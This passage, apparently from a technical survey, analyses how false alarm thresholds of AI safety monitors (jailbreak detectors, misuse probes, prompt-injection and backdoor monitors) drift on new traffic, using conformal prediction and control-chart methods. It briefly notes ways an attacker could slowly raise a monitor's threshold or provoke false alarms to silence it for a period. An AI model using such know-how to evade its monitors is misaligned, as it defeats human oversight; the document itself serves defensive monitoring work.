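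A high false alarm count in deployment can mean that traffic has drifted or that the baseline sample happened to put the threshold too low. Without drift, the false alarm count among new benign sessions follows the beta-binomial distribution introduced earlier. Marques (2023) proves this for a batch of any size in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. The proof assumes that no scores are tied and that the baseline and new sessions are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

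The proof adds the new sessions one at a time. In the running example, the first new score is equally likely to take any of 501 places among the baseline scores, and five of those places are above the threshold. The chance of an alarm is therefore 5/501. If the first session sets off an alarm, there are now six places above the threshold out of 502, so the chance for the second session is 6/502. Otherwise it is 5/502. After N sessions with K alarms, the chance that the next one sets off an alarm is

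(5 + K)/(501 + N).

Multiplying these chances along every possible sequence gives the distribution of K. For a threshold at the r-th highest of m baseline scores,

P(K = k) = C(N, k) · m! (k + r − 1)! (N − k + m − r)! / ((r − 1)! (m − r)! (m + N)!),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N sessions set off alarms.

To check whether an alarm count is too high, an operator can rank the day's 2,000 new scores together with the 500 baseline scores. The monitor has raised at least k alarms exactly when the top k + 4 places include no more than four baseline sessions. Without drift, baseline sessions should fill about a fifth of those places.

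Suppose the first day brings 38 false alarms, the expected number in the example with the new task type. The top 42 places then include at most four baseline sessions, when 8.4 would be expected without drift. The chance of this without drift is 5.7%, which is somewhat suspicious but compatible with an unlucky baseline. If the first day instead brings 68 false alarms, the expected number after a rise of half a standard deviation, the top 72 places include at most four baseline sessions, when 14.4 would be expected without drift. The chance of that without drift is about one in 2,000, so drift is a much better explanation. Without drift, the number of false alarms on the first day is between 5 and 43 about 96% of the time.

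Waiting for more traffic barely helps the developer recognise moderate drift. After a week at 38 false alarms a day, or 266 in 14,000 sessions, the chance of seeing at least that many without drift is still about 4%. By then the developer knows the deployed false-alarm rate quite precisely, but a threshold set from 500 baseline scores could have had that rate without drift. A larger baseline helps much more. If the threshold were the 100th-highest of 10,000 baseline scores, the chance of 38 or more false alarms on the first day without drift would be less than one in 1,000.

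The same calculation can show when a monitor is raising unusually few alarms. Without drift, the chance of four or fewer alarms on the first day is only 2%. But if scores fall by half a standard deviation, the expected count is about five, so one day often won't be enough to detect the change. Counting over more days helps in this case, because only 0.7% of baselines would give a long-run rate of 0.24% or lower without drift.

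If the result is ambiguous, the developer can score a fresh set of evaluation sessions from the same source as the baseline. The fresh and deployed sessions face the same threshold, so chance error in the original baseline can't explain a difference between their false alarm rates. Suppose 2,000 fresh evaluation sessions produce 20 false alarms and 2,000 deployed sessions produce 38. If the two groups had the same false alarm rate, whatever it was, the deployed sessions would have about a 1% chance of accounting for 38 or more of the 58 alarms. If the evaluation sessions also produced 38, chance error in the original baseline would be a more likely explanation than drift.

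Fresh evaluation sessions also help catch programming mistakes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing observed error rates with the theoretical distribution, and treats a poor match as a sign of a faulty implementation. If a count falls far outside the beta-binomial range on data from the same source as the baseline, drift can't be the cause, so the developer should look for a bug, such as a different prompt format or a threshold applied to the wrong version of the score.

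The check depends on an accurate count of false alarms. Reviewers have to remove true alarms before counting, and related sessions need to count as one unit.

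## False alarm rates measured when thresholds met new traffic

Several research groups have measured how much a monitor's false alarm rate changes on new data, usually by setting a threshold on one collection of benign data and counting the alarms it raises on another. In experiments published in 2026, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign inputs flagged between 0.56% and 79% of them. The rate depended much more on whether the new data came from the same source as the baseline than on the size of the baseline, which explains little of that range.

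### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open-weight language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal state, and the fifth measures only a prompt's perplexity, or how improbable its text is. For each detector and model, they set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. They then scored 500 benign prompts from each of two collections of real user prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat.

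The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states layer by layer with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Its false alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. The table gives the ToxicChat rates for all five detectors.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Supervised probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
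| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 baseline prompts, some of these rates would differ from 5% by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore calculated how high a measured rate could plausibly be without drift, and got a one-sided 95% bound of about 9%. The beta-binomial distribution from the previous section gives almost the same figure. Common software puts the 95th percentile of 200 scores just above the 11th-highest score, and a threshold there would flag more than 8.9% of 500 new prompts only about one time in 20. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above 9%, and most of the combinations stay above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

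Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, which brought the false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts close to 5%. That baseline was more relevant than the Dolly one and five times as large, and either difference could have explained the improvement. They therefore cut the ToxicChat baseline to the size of the Dolly one and set MTK's threshold again. The false alarm rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number.

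Part of the problem was that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples that MTK compares prompts with. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the baseline, but other Dolly prompts resemble them, so they score low and pull the threshold down. The supervised probe has the same weakness because it trained on the same examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector stores no examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts.

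Another possibility is that some of the "benign" user prompts were really attacks, but the results hardly changed when Tehabsim and colleagues removed the WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Thresholds set on one collection of user prompts worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

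Setting the threshold on ToxicChat gave MTK false alarm rates between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average detection over twelve families of attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The monitor had not become worse, since the higher detection figures had come with false alarm rates of 23.6% and 11.6%. Anyone who took those figures as performance at a 5% false alarm rate would have greatly overestimated the detector. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, MTK's average detection was between 12.5% and 36.9%.

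Small errors in the threshold also affected detection. For the family of attacks on Llama 2 mentioned earlier, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the measured false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. When a threshold is set for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 baseline prompts, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points, even without drift. Two developers using the same procedure on different samples could therefore easily get opposite results for this family.

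### New tasks and new benchmarks

Two studies of models that read both images and text found similar gaps. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds on the training data of one safety benchmark, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. On that benchmark's test data, the rates averaged 5.1% and 6.0% for the two scoring methods tried. On a second benchmark, they averaged 19.5% and 17.4%. Because the thresholds nearly held on fresh data from the first benchmark, sampling error can't account for the much higher rates on the second. Results also varied between models, and with one of the prompts, one Llama model's rate fell from 5.0% on the training data to 1.1% on the second benchmark.

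*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports even larger errors for probes moved between two datasets. With a 5% target, the false alarm rate reached 79% on one model and 67% on the other. The probes missed the false alarm requirement in 9 of 16 configurations on the first model and 11 of 16 on the second. The extreme rates all came from moving the probes in one direction, while rates in the other direction stayed below about 22%. When the threshold was reset on benign data from the new dataset, the probes met the requirement in every configuration.

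New tasks can raise the false alarm rate even within one benchmark. Gao audited activation probes in four settings, using the certified ranks described earlier, at 95% confidence. These ranks include a safety margin, so without drift the false alarm rate should average well below the certified limit. The table compares that expected average, calculated from the Beta law, with the rate Gao measured.

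| What the probe predicts | Baseline units | 5% limit: expected | 5% limit: measured | 10% limit: expected | 10% limit: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 372 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| Whether a web agent's task will fail | 23 | – | – | – | – |

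The web-agent setting had too few baseline units to set any threshold. In the other three settings, five of the six thresholds kept false alarms within their limits. Of the 969 test requests behind the refusal figures, 207 also appeared in the benchmark's training data. On the other 762, the false alarm rate at the 10% limit was 6.4%, so the overlap had not made the threshold look better than it was.

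The exception was AgentDojo, where the threshold certified for a 10% false alarm rate flagged 14 of 75 safe test cases. Without drift, the chance of 14 or more false alarms is about 0.0017. The size of the excess is uncertain because there were so few cases, and the exact 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%. A comparison monitor that used only the visible text and task information flagged 15 of the 75, so switching from activations to text would not have avoided the mismatch.

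Gao's calculation assumes 100 independent baseline cases. But Gao split the cases by user task, and several cases can share one task, so they may not be independent. If every five cases shared a task and scored identically, the threshold would in effect be the highest of 20 independent scores. The probability of a true false alarm rate above 18.7% would then be about 0.016, roughly ten times Gao's figure of 0.0017. Drift is still the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than Gao's calculation implies.

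How far the false alarm rate exceeded its limit also depended on the alarm unit. Gao's main analysis counts ten attempts at the same case as one unit. With one attempt per case and a new threshold to match, the text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 8.8% at the 10% limit, and a monitor that combined text and activations had 11.8%. With five attempts the rates were 12.1% and 10.6%, and with ten both were 20%. The ten-attempt result is a poor guide to the false alarm rate for an agent that runs each task once.

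Monitors with high AUROCs still missed many cases at these thresholds. The combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes requests but caught only 64% of them at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. For refusals, its AUROC was 0.935, and it caught 72% and 78% of them at the same limits. The small baseline partly explains the missed high-stakes requests. With 69 units, a 5% limit raises the threshold to the highest baseline score, and the monitor's measured false alarm rate was only 0.7%. On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction at least once.

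The alarms on AgentDojo also clustered in one group of tasks. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, as did both of the text-based monitor's false alarms. That monitor's false alarm rate was 14% for safe Slack cases and 2.7% overall. Two false alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how one group of users can get most of the interruptions even when the average rate is acceptable.

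Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail that flags an AI email assistant's replies when they closely resemble stored emails it has read, because copying can spread malicious instructions from one agent to the next. Copying can also be legitimate, and half of Xiao's legitimate requests asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. For each of two language models, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies as a baseline and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that at most three of them would trigger an alarm.

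Neither baseline produced any alarms at its threshold, which can happen only if the top four scores in each are tied. When the request templates and the formats of the stored emails were new, the guardrail flagged 15 of one model's 192 legitimate replies (7.8%) and 69 of the other's 192 (35.9%).

The 192 baseline replies came from 24 request templates. In the worst case, where replies to one template all score the same, each threshold is the highest of 24 independent scores. Without any drift, the true false alarm rate would then exceed 7.8% about 14% of the time, so the first model's result could come from an unlucky choice of templates. The rate would exceed 35.9% only about once in 40,000 times, so the second model's result almost certainly reflects a real difference between the old and new requests. In an earlier run, where the baseline and the test shared their templates, the guardrail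 raised no false alarms on the first model's test replies. Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

The new threshold also reduced detection, catching only one of the 19 replies that passed a working instruction on to later agents. The guardrail's default setting caught 11 of them, but it also flagged 70 of the first model's 192 legitimate replies. The monitor's ranking contributed to the problem as well as its threshold, because many legitimate replies scored higher than the harmful ones.

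### A threshold that was too high for ordinary work

Alfano and colleagues saw the false alarm rate fall on new traffic instead of rise. They calibrated their cyber-misuse probe on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a benign session. The baseline was 3,846 benign sessions, many of them about security work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of benign test sessions from the same sources, which is within sampling error, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat.

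Some of those coding sessions reached a million tokens, while the longest baseline session had about 221,000. Length alone should have raised the false alarm rate, but the sessions' ordinary content evidently lowered it by more.

The 5.4% average also hides large differences between the sources of the test sessions, which Alfano and colleagues list in an appendix.

| Source of benign sessions | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
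|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions from automated attack testing | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (data vendor) | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat (not in the baseline) | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The baseline included the first four sources, so the threshold was right for their mixture but not for any single source. The highest rate, from Gray Swan, is also the least certain: the published percentages imply 11 alarms in only 57 benign sessions, and the standard error is 8.6 percentage points. Far more data supports the gap between deployment data and synthetic sessions. A developer who calibrated only on the synthetic sessions would have set a much lower threshold and had many more false alarms in deployment.

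With 2,000 benign sessions a day, a 5% target means 100 false alarms. At the rates in the table, a service whose traffic resembled the deployment data would get 139, and a service for ordinary coding would get 11. If the coding service can tolerate false alarms in 1% of sessions, it could use the 5% setting, which stays below 1% on ordinary coding. The probe caught 94% of harmful test sessions at that setting, compared with 80% at the 1% setting. A developer who calibrates on unusually suspicious benign data can therefore miss many more harmful sessions than necessary, without any visible sign of a problem.

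Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on 750 benign cybersecurity requests from a public benchmark. It flagged 5.7% at the 5% setting and 2.0% at the 1% setting. These rates look close to their targets, but each item was a single request. A long session has far more chances of a false alarm, so a session with several such requests would probably set off an alarm more often.

Wen and colleagues' backdoor monitor raised false alarms on harmless requests mostly when the replies were very short. Among the 5% of harmless replies with the most suspicious scores, the median length was 2 tokens, compared with 113 overall. If a product change doubled the share of one-word answers, a threshold set at that 5% point could raise nearly twice as many false alarms, even if replies of any given length scored as before. Wen and colleagues measured how the monitor's normal scores differed between types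 of work, as described earlier, but not how many false alarms a threshold set on one type would raise on another.

### The measurements side by side

The table covers the experiments in which researchers measured a false alarm rate on new data. Gao's nominal rates are upper limits, Xiao's are the highest rates the rule allowed in the baseline, and the rest are targets.

| Study | Baseline | New data | Nominal rate | Measured rate |
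|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues | About 1,000 user prompts | Same collection | 5% | 3.2% to 5.4% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 200 curated prompts | Real users' prompts | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Gao, refusals | 372 requests | Same benchmark | 10% | 8.7% |
| Gao, AgentDojo | 100 cases | Same benchmark, new tasks | 10% | 18.7% |
| Alfano and colleagues | 3,846 sessions | Same sources | 5% | 5.4% |
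| Alfano and colleagues | 3,846 sessions | Ordinary coding | 5% | 0.56% |
| Xiao | 192 replies, 24 templates | New templates and formats | 1.6% | 7.8% and 35.9% |
| *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* | Training data of one benchmark | Same benchmark | 5% | 5.1% and 6.0% |
| *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* | Training data of one benchmark | Another benchmark | 5% | 19.5% and 17.4% |
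| *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* | One dataset | Another dataset | 5% | Up to 67% and 79% |

When the new data came from the same source and the same kinds of task, the measured false alarm rate was between 0.6 and 1.2 times the nominal rate. When the source or the tasks changed, it ranged from a ninth of the nominal rate to more than twenty times it. Baselines of a few hundred units worked well without such a change, but with one, even a baseline of nearly 4,000 units gave a rate that was off by a factor of nine.

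The direction of the error seems to depend on whether the baseline scores higher or lower than the new traffic. Dolly's tidy instructions score lower than what real users type, so a threshold based on them is too low. Alfano and colleagues' baseline contains a lot of legitimate security work, which scores higher than ordinary programming, so their threshold is too high for programmers. The size of the error is much harder to guess than its direction, which a developer can often predict by asking which benign sessions look most like attacks and whether the baseline has more or fewer of them than the new traffic will.

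We can compare these results with the drift calculations in the previous section if we assume that scores are normally distributed and that the new data shifts them all by the same amount. MTK's false alarm rates on ToxicChat then correspond to an upward shift of between 0.45 and 1.04 standard deviations, and the coding sessions to a downward shift of 0.9. Shifts of half to one standard deviation are therefore realistic when the source of the data changes. With a 1% target, MTK's shifts would have produced false alarm rates of roughly 3% to 10%, or 60 to 200 false alarms a day in the running example.

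That extrapolation is necessary because most of these experiments used targets of 5% or 10%, while a monitor that interrupts people needs 1% or less. Measuring lower rates takes more benign data than most of the studies had. At a true rate of 1%, 500 test prompts produce about five false alarms, and ten would not be very surprising even if the threshold were set perfectly.

### What a dataset swap leaves out

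Most of these experiments replace one dataset with another in a single step, whereas a real service changes gradually, with weekly cycles and occasional jumps when a new model or tool arrives. Swapping datasets can show that a threshold set on one kind of data fails on another, but not how soon a threshold goes wrong after launch or how often a developer should check it. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, instead followed a chat log over time and found that thresholds set on early weeks for a nominal 1% false alarm rate fired on 12% of later clean weeks.

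Researchers choose the datasets because they are public, and often because they expect a difference, rather than sampling deployments at random. Averaging the measured rates would therefore not give the typical error of a live monitor. A developer whose evaluation sessions imitate the company's own users may do much better than the Dolly thresholds did. Swapping datasets also changes many things at once, including topic, length, formatting and labelling rules, so it seldom reveals which change moved the scores.

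Labelling errors are a particular problem when false alarm rates are low. WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process, and Alfano and colleagues used a language model as the judge. When they examined material that their probe had flagged in harmful sessions despite a benign label, much of it did appear harmful. A monitor that has a true false alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of harmful sessions will have a measured false alarm rate of 1.8% if 1 in 100 sessions in the "benign" test set is actually harmful. The developer may then mistake the mislabelling for drift.

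For process alarms, even the test without drift can be too easy. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes drift detectors whose normal test streams all consist of harmless prompts from one dataset. According to the paper, production traffic may vary more, and real requests are correlated in time. The detectors' thresholds also come from only 50 normal streams. The 97th percentile of 50 values usually falls between the second- and third-highest, and by the Beta law such a threshold has an average false alarm rate between 4% and 6% instead of the intended 3%.

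Resetting a threshold worked well in these experiments partly because the researchers reset it with benign data from the same collection they tested it on, whereas a developer resets a threshold with last month's sessions and applies it to next month's. A better experiment would freeze a monitor's threshold at launch, have reviewers label its alarms every week for several months, and rescore the original baseline after each model update. The weekly counts would show how fast the false alarm rate changes, and the rescored baseline would show how much of the change came from the model rather than the users.

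AI companies are in the best position to run that experiment, but the figures they have published on live traffic are much less detailed. Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their research informed that deployment, but the error rates described earlier come from test sets that imitate production conditions, such as very long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. That figure includes any correct refusals, so it isn't quite a false alarm rate, and a single number can't show drift. It does give a sense of what a live service can tolerate. In the running example, 0.38% would be about 8 sessions a day, well below the 20 the developer planned for, yet Cunningham and colleagues say this rate, together with 23% more computation, limited how practical the system was to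 deploy.

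## Cleaning and updating the baseline during deployment

A developer whose threshold no longer fits the traffic will want to compute a new one from recent sessions. But nobody has checked most of those sessions, so some may be harmful. The evaluation sessions used to set the original threshold can have the same problem.

### Harmful sessions in the baseline

Suppose 0.5% of the 500 sessions treated as benign in the running example are harmful, which is two or three sessions. If there are three, and they have the three highest scores, the fifth-highest score in the baseline is only the second-highest among the benign sessions. As calculated earlier, a threshold there has an average false alarm rate of 0.4% and catches 64% of harmful sessions instead of 75%.

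Collecting more data doesn't help if the harmful share stays the same. Even with unlimited data, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm target on a baseline with 0.5% contamination has a false alarm rate of 0.65% and catches 70% of harmful sessions. Contamination has a much larger effect at stricter targets. At a 0.1% target, the same contamination cuts detection from 46% to 19%, because about 95% of the baseline scores above the threshold belong to harmful sessions.

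Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. If the baseline has n₀ benign and n₁ harmful sessions, the average false alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the harmful baseline sessions that score at or below the threshold. In the example F is 0, and the bound is 0.40%. If all three harmful sessions had low scores instead, F would be 1 and the bound 1.006%. A little contamination can therefore cost a lot of detection, but it can hardly raise the false alarm rate.

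### Why deleting the top scores goes wrong

Deleting the highest scores from the baseline probably removes some harmful sessions, but it also removes benign sessions that score high. The threshold has to allow for those benign sessions, so deleting them makes it too low.

Deleting outliers repeatedly raises the false alarm rate further. When the threshold is the fifth-highest score, four sessions always score above it. If the developer deletes those four as outliers and again sets the threshold at the fifth-highest remaining score, it moves to what was originally the ninth-highest, and the average false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. Four more sessions are now above the threshold and look like outliers. After five rounds the rate is 5%, or 100 false alarms a day, even if every deleted session was benign. If the developer instead computes the threshold from a fitted normal curve, it eventually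 stops moving, but by then the false alarm rate is about 1.4%.

Phase I cleaning avoids this because it removes a point only when someone has found its cause. For a monitor, the equivalent is to have someone read the highest-scoring sessions and remove only the harmful ones.

Bashari and colleagues compared these options on six image datasets with a 1% target. They deleted as many of the highest scores as there were outliers in the baseline, a number a real developer would not know. For the reviewed version, they checked the true labels of the 50 highest scores and removed only the outliers among them.

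| Outliers in the baseline | False alarm rate, outliers left in | Top scores deleted | Top 50 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

With 5% of the baseline contaminated, removing all the contamination would have nearly doubled detection, and reviewing 50 items achieved most of that gain. Labeling 50 randomly sampled items instead, to build a small clean baseline, produced a detector that never raised an alarm, because 50 items are too few to set a 1% threshold.

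In the running example, the review takes even less work. Reviewers can read down from the highest score and stop at the fifth benign session, since nothing below it affects the threshold. With three harmful sessions at the top, they read eight sessions. This works only if reviewers can recognise harm, and they should decide whether each session is harmful without letting its score influence them.

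### Whether to update at all

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as traffic drifts. Updating it with live traffic lets it follow the drift, but it can also absorb the change the monitor is supposed to detect. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes the two approaches as opposite extremes of a trade-off between bias and variance. Fixed estimates need a lot of data to detect shifts well. Updating adds data, but some of it may come from after a shift.

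The case for a fixed baseline is strongest when someone might exploit the updates. If the baseline is updated, an attacker who can raise the scores of ordinary-looking traffic slowly enough will raise the threshold too. A fixed baseline also allows comparisons against the same reference months later. The case for updating is that reviewers will otherwise compensate for a stale threshold without calculating a new one. If they get 68 false alarms a day instead of 20, they will skip most of them or ask for a higher threshold.

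Statistics can show that scores have changed but not whether the new state is acceptable. The new sessions belong in the baseline if scores rose because the developer launched a coding tool, but not if they rose because users found a way to misuse it. Both cases can produce the same distribution of scores, so someone has to read a sample of sessions and decide. That person shouldn't be responsible only for reducing the review backlog, because raising the threshold always shortens it. Automatic updates don't avoid the problem, because they accept every change too gradual for them to detect.

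### Self-starting charts and cautious updating

Self-starting charts, which Hawkins introduced in 1987, have no separate Phase I. They compare each new observation with the mean x̄ₙ and standard deviation sₙ of all the earlier ones. Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, gives the steps for normal data:

1. Compute T = (Xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ)/sₙ.
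2. Multiply T by √(n/(n + 1)). In control, the result follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in both estimates.
3. Convert that value to the standard normal value with the same probability below it, and add it to a CUSUM.
4. Include Xₙ₊₁ in the mean and standard deviation, and repeat.

This handles estimation error well, but it handles an early change badly. Bourazas simulated a rise of half a standard deviation on two-sided charts with an in-control ARL of 370. When the rise came after 100 normal observations, the chart designed for that size of shift took 46 observations on average to detect it. When it came after only 10, the chart took 289, not much less than the average time to a false alarm. The delay is so long because the raised observations also shift the running mean. After 10 normal and 90 raised observations, the mean has moved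 0.45 of the 0.5 standard deviations, so the next raised observation looks almost normal. Larger shifts are detected sooner. For a rise of two standard deviations, the average delay was 5 observations after 100 normal ones and 12 after 10.

A self-starting chart could track daily average scores after a model update, when no baseline exists for the new model. It would rarely detect a small problem that began in the first two weeks.

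Cautious parameter learning tries to keep such observations out. Capizzi and Masarotto (2019), in *CautiousLearning*, provide software for charts that delay updates to the estimates. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, explain and test the rule. New observations wait outside the baseline until

Σ ((Xⱼ − x̄)/s)² < A·d − B,

where d is the number waiting, x̄ and s are the current estimates, and the sum runs over the waiting observations. Capizzi and Masarotto suggest A = 1.5 and B = 50. In control, each term averages about 1, so the left side grows by 1 per observation and the right side by 1.5. The right side starts 50 behind and catches up after about 100 observations. If the mean has shifted by δ standard deviations, each term averages 1 + δ². A shift of half a standard deviation therefore doubles the wait to 200 observations,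 and on average a shift above 0.71 prevents updates altogether.

Whether 200 observations is long enough depends on how quickly the chart detects the shift. A Shewhart chart with an ARL of 500 takes 202 observations on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. In simulations with 50 baseline observations and an ARL of 370, Huberts and colleagues found that more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated their baselines with shifted data before they signalled.

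Updating the baseline sometimes helped even when the added observations had shifted. With only 50 baseline observations, the guaranteed limits described earlier have to be very wide, at 3.61 estimated standard deviations. Adding 115 observations shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation biases the estimates slightly but allows a limit of 3.26, and these limits were more accurate on average. With 500 or more baseline observations, updating often made the charts worse, and Huberts and colleagues recommend leaving the estimates alone if the shifts of interest are at most one standard deviation.

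They also propose adjusting A and B to the baseline size and to the smallest shift that matters. On torque measurements from a truck factory, with 102 baseline observations, their settings detected a shift more than two batches of 17 measurements sooner than A = 1.5 and B = 50, which never updated the baseline. This result comes from one dataset, in which the shift was large enough to see by eye.

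All of this assumes that the normal state is constant and that updates only improve the estimate of it. An AI developer with thousands of baseline sessions gains little from a better estimate. Such a developer updates because the normal state itself has changed, but the rule treats change as a warning and so hinders the update. The warning is still useful as a trigger for human review. Capizzi and Masarotto advise repeating the Phase I cleaning after a signal, using all the data so far. Huberts and colleagues say that updating is often inadvisable when nobody can tell a false alarm from a real one.

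### Rolling windows

The simplest adaptive threshold is a percentile of recent scores, such as the 99th percentile of last week's. If nobody labels the sessions, this fixes the share of all sessions, including harmful ones, that set off an alarm.

Suppose harmful sessions rise to 2% of traffic, or 40 a day. The original threshold would raise about 50 alarms a day, 30 of them true. Once the window has filled with the new traffic, the rolling threshold raises 20 alarms a day, the same number as before the rise. The alarm count therefore reflects neither the increase in harmful sessions nor the drop in detection from 75% to 45%.

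Leaving out every session that set off an alarm causes the opposite error, because it deletes the top scores from the baseline. Each new threshold then flags the top 1% of the sessions that fell below the previous one, so after one refresh the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. After a year of monthly refreshes it is 12%, or 245 false alarms a day, even without drift. The window should leave out only sessions that a reviewer has found to be harmful.

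Reviews take time, so the baseline window needs a lag. A 30-day window that ends a week before the present gives reviewers a week to find harmful sessions before those sessions affect the threshold. If benign scores drift up by 0.01 standard deviations a day, the threshold lags by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the false alarm rate settles near 1.8%. With a fixed threshold, the rate would pass 9% after 100 days.

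A rolling window is a poor reference for process alarms, though. If scores rose at a tenth of that speed, today's average would be only about 0.02 standard deviations above the window's, which is about one standard error for an average of 2,000 independent sessions. The chart would probably never signal, even though scores would rise by 0.37 standard deviations in a year. Comparing the same traffic with the launch sample would reveal the change.

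### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after every observation. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), the method replaces the fixed target α with a working level αₜ. Applied to a monitor, the threshold at time t is the score that a share αₜ of recent benign sessions exceeded. After each benign session,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

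where errₜ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false alarm lowers αₜ and raises the threshold. Each quiet session does a little of the reverse.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T observations the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

If αₜ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and no false alarms can occur, so αₜ rises again. The reverse happens if it goes above 1. αₜ therefore stays within a limited range, and because it records the accumulated difference between the target and the errors, that difference is bounded too. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the bound holds under any drift.

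The guarantee is weak over short periods. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 10 percentage points after one day of the running example and 0.1 points after 100 days. As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, the guarantee covers only the average over the stream. A monitor could meet it by flagging nothing for weeks and nearly everything for a few hours.

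The step size must be chosen carefully when the target false-alarm rate is low. Gibbs and Candès chose theirs for a 10% error rate on daily share prices. With that step size and a 1% target, three false alarms in quick succession would push αₜ below zero, and the monitor would raise no alarms for about 97 sessions, or 70 minutes. An attacker could provoke those false alarms. A step ten times smaller avoids this, but after 100 days it would only guarantee an average false-alarm rate within about one percentage point of the 1% target.

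The guarantee also depends on knowing errₜ. In the share price experiments, the true value arrived every day, and the adaptive method stayed near its target through the 2008 financial crisis while the fixed one failed. With a monitor, someone has to review an alarm to learn whether it was false. If the developer counts every alarm as an error, the method holds the total alarm rate at 1% and has the same flaw as the unlabelled rolling window. Only the alarms need labels, because a session without an alarm can't be a false alarm, and counting a missed harmful session as benign hardly changes αₜ. Reviewers who read all 20 alarms a day already supply nearly everything the method needs, though with a delay.

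### Conformal test martingales

The methods described so far adjust a threshold. Conformal test martingales instead test for a change in the stream, so they produce process alarms. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining.

Each new score gets a p-value, its rank among all the scores so far, including the baseline, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. That is exact for a baseline of any size, because each score joins the comparison set after its turn. (The p-values that Bates and colleagues studied all used one fixed baseline, which made them dependent.)

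A gambler then bets against uniformity, starting with a capital of 1. At each step the capital is multiplied by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

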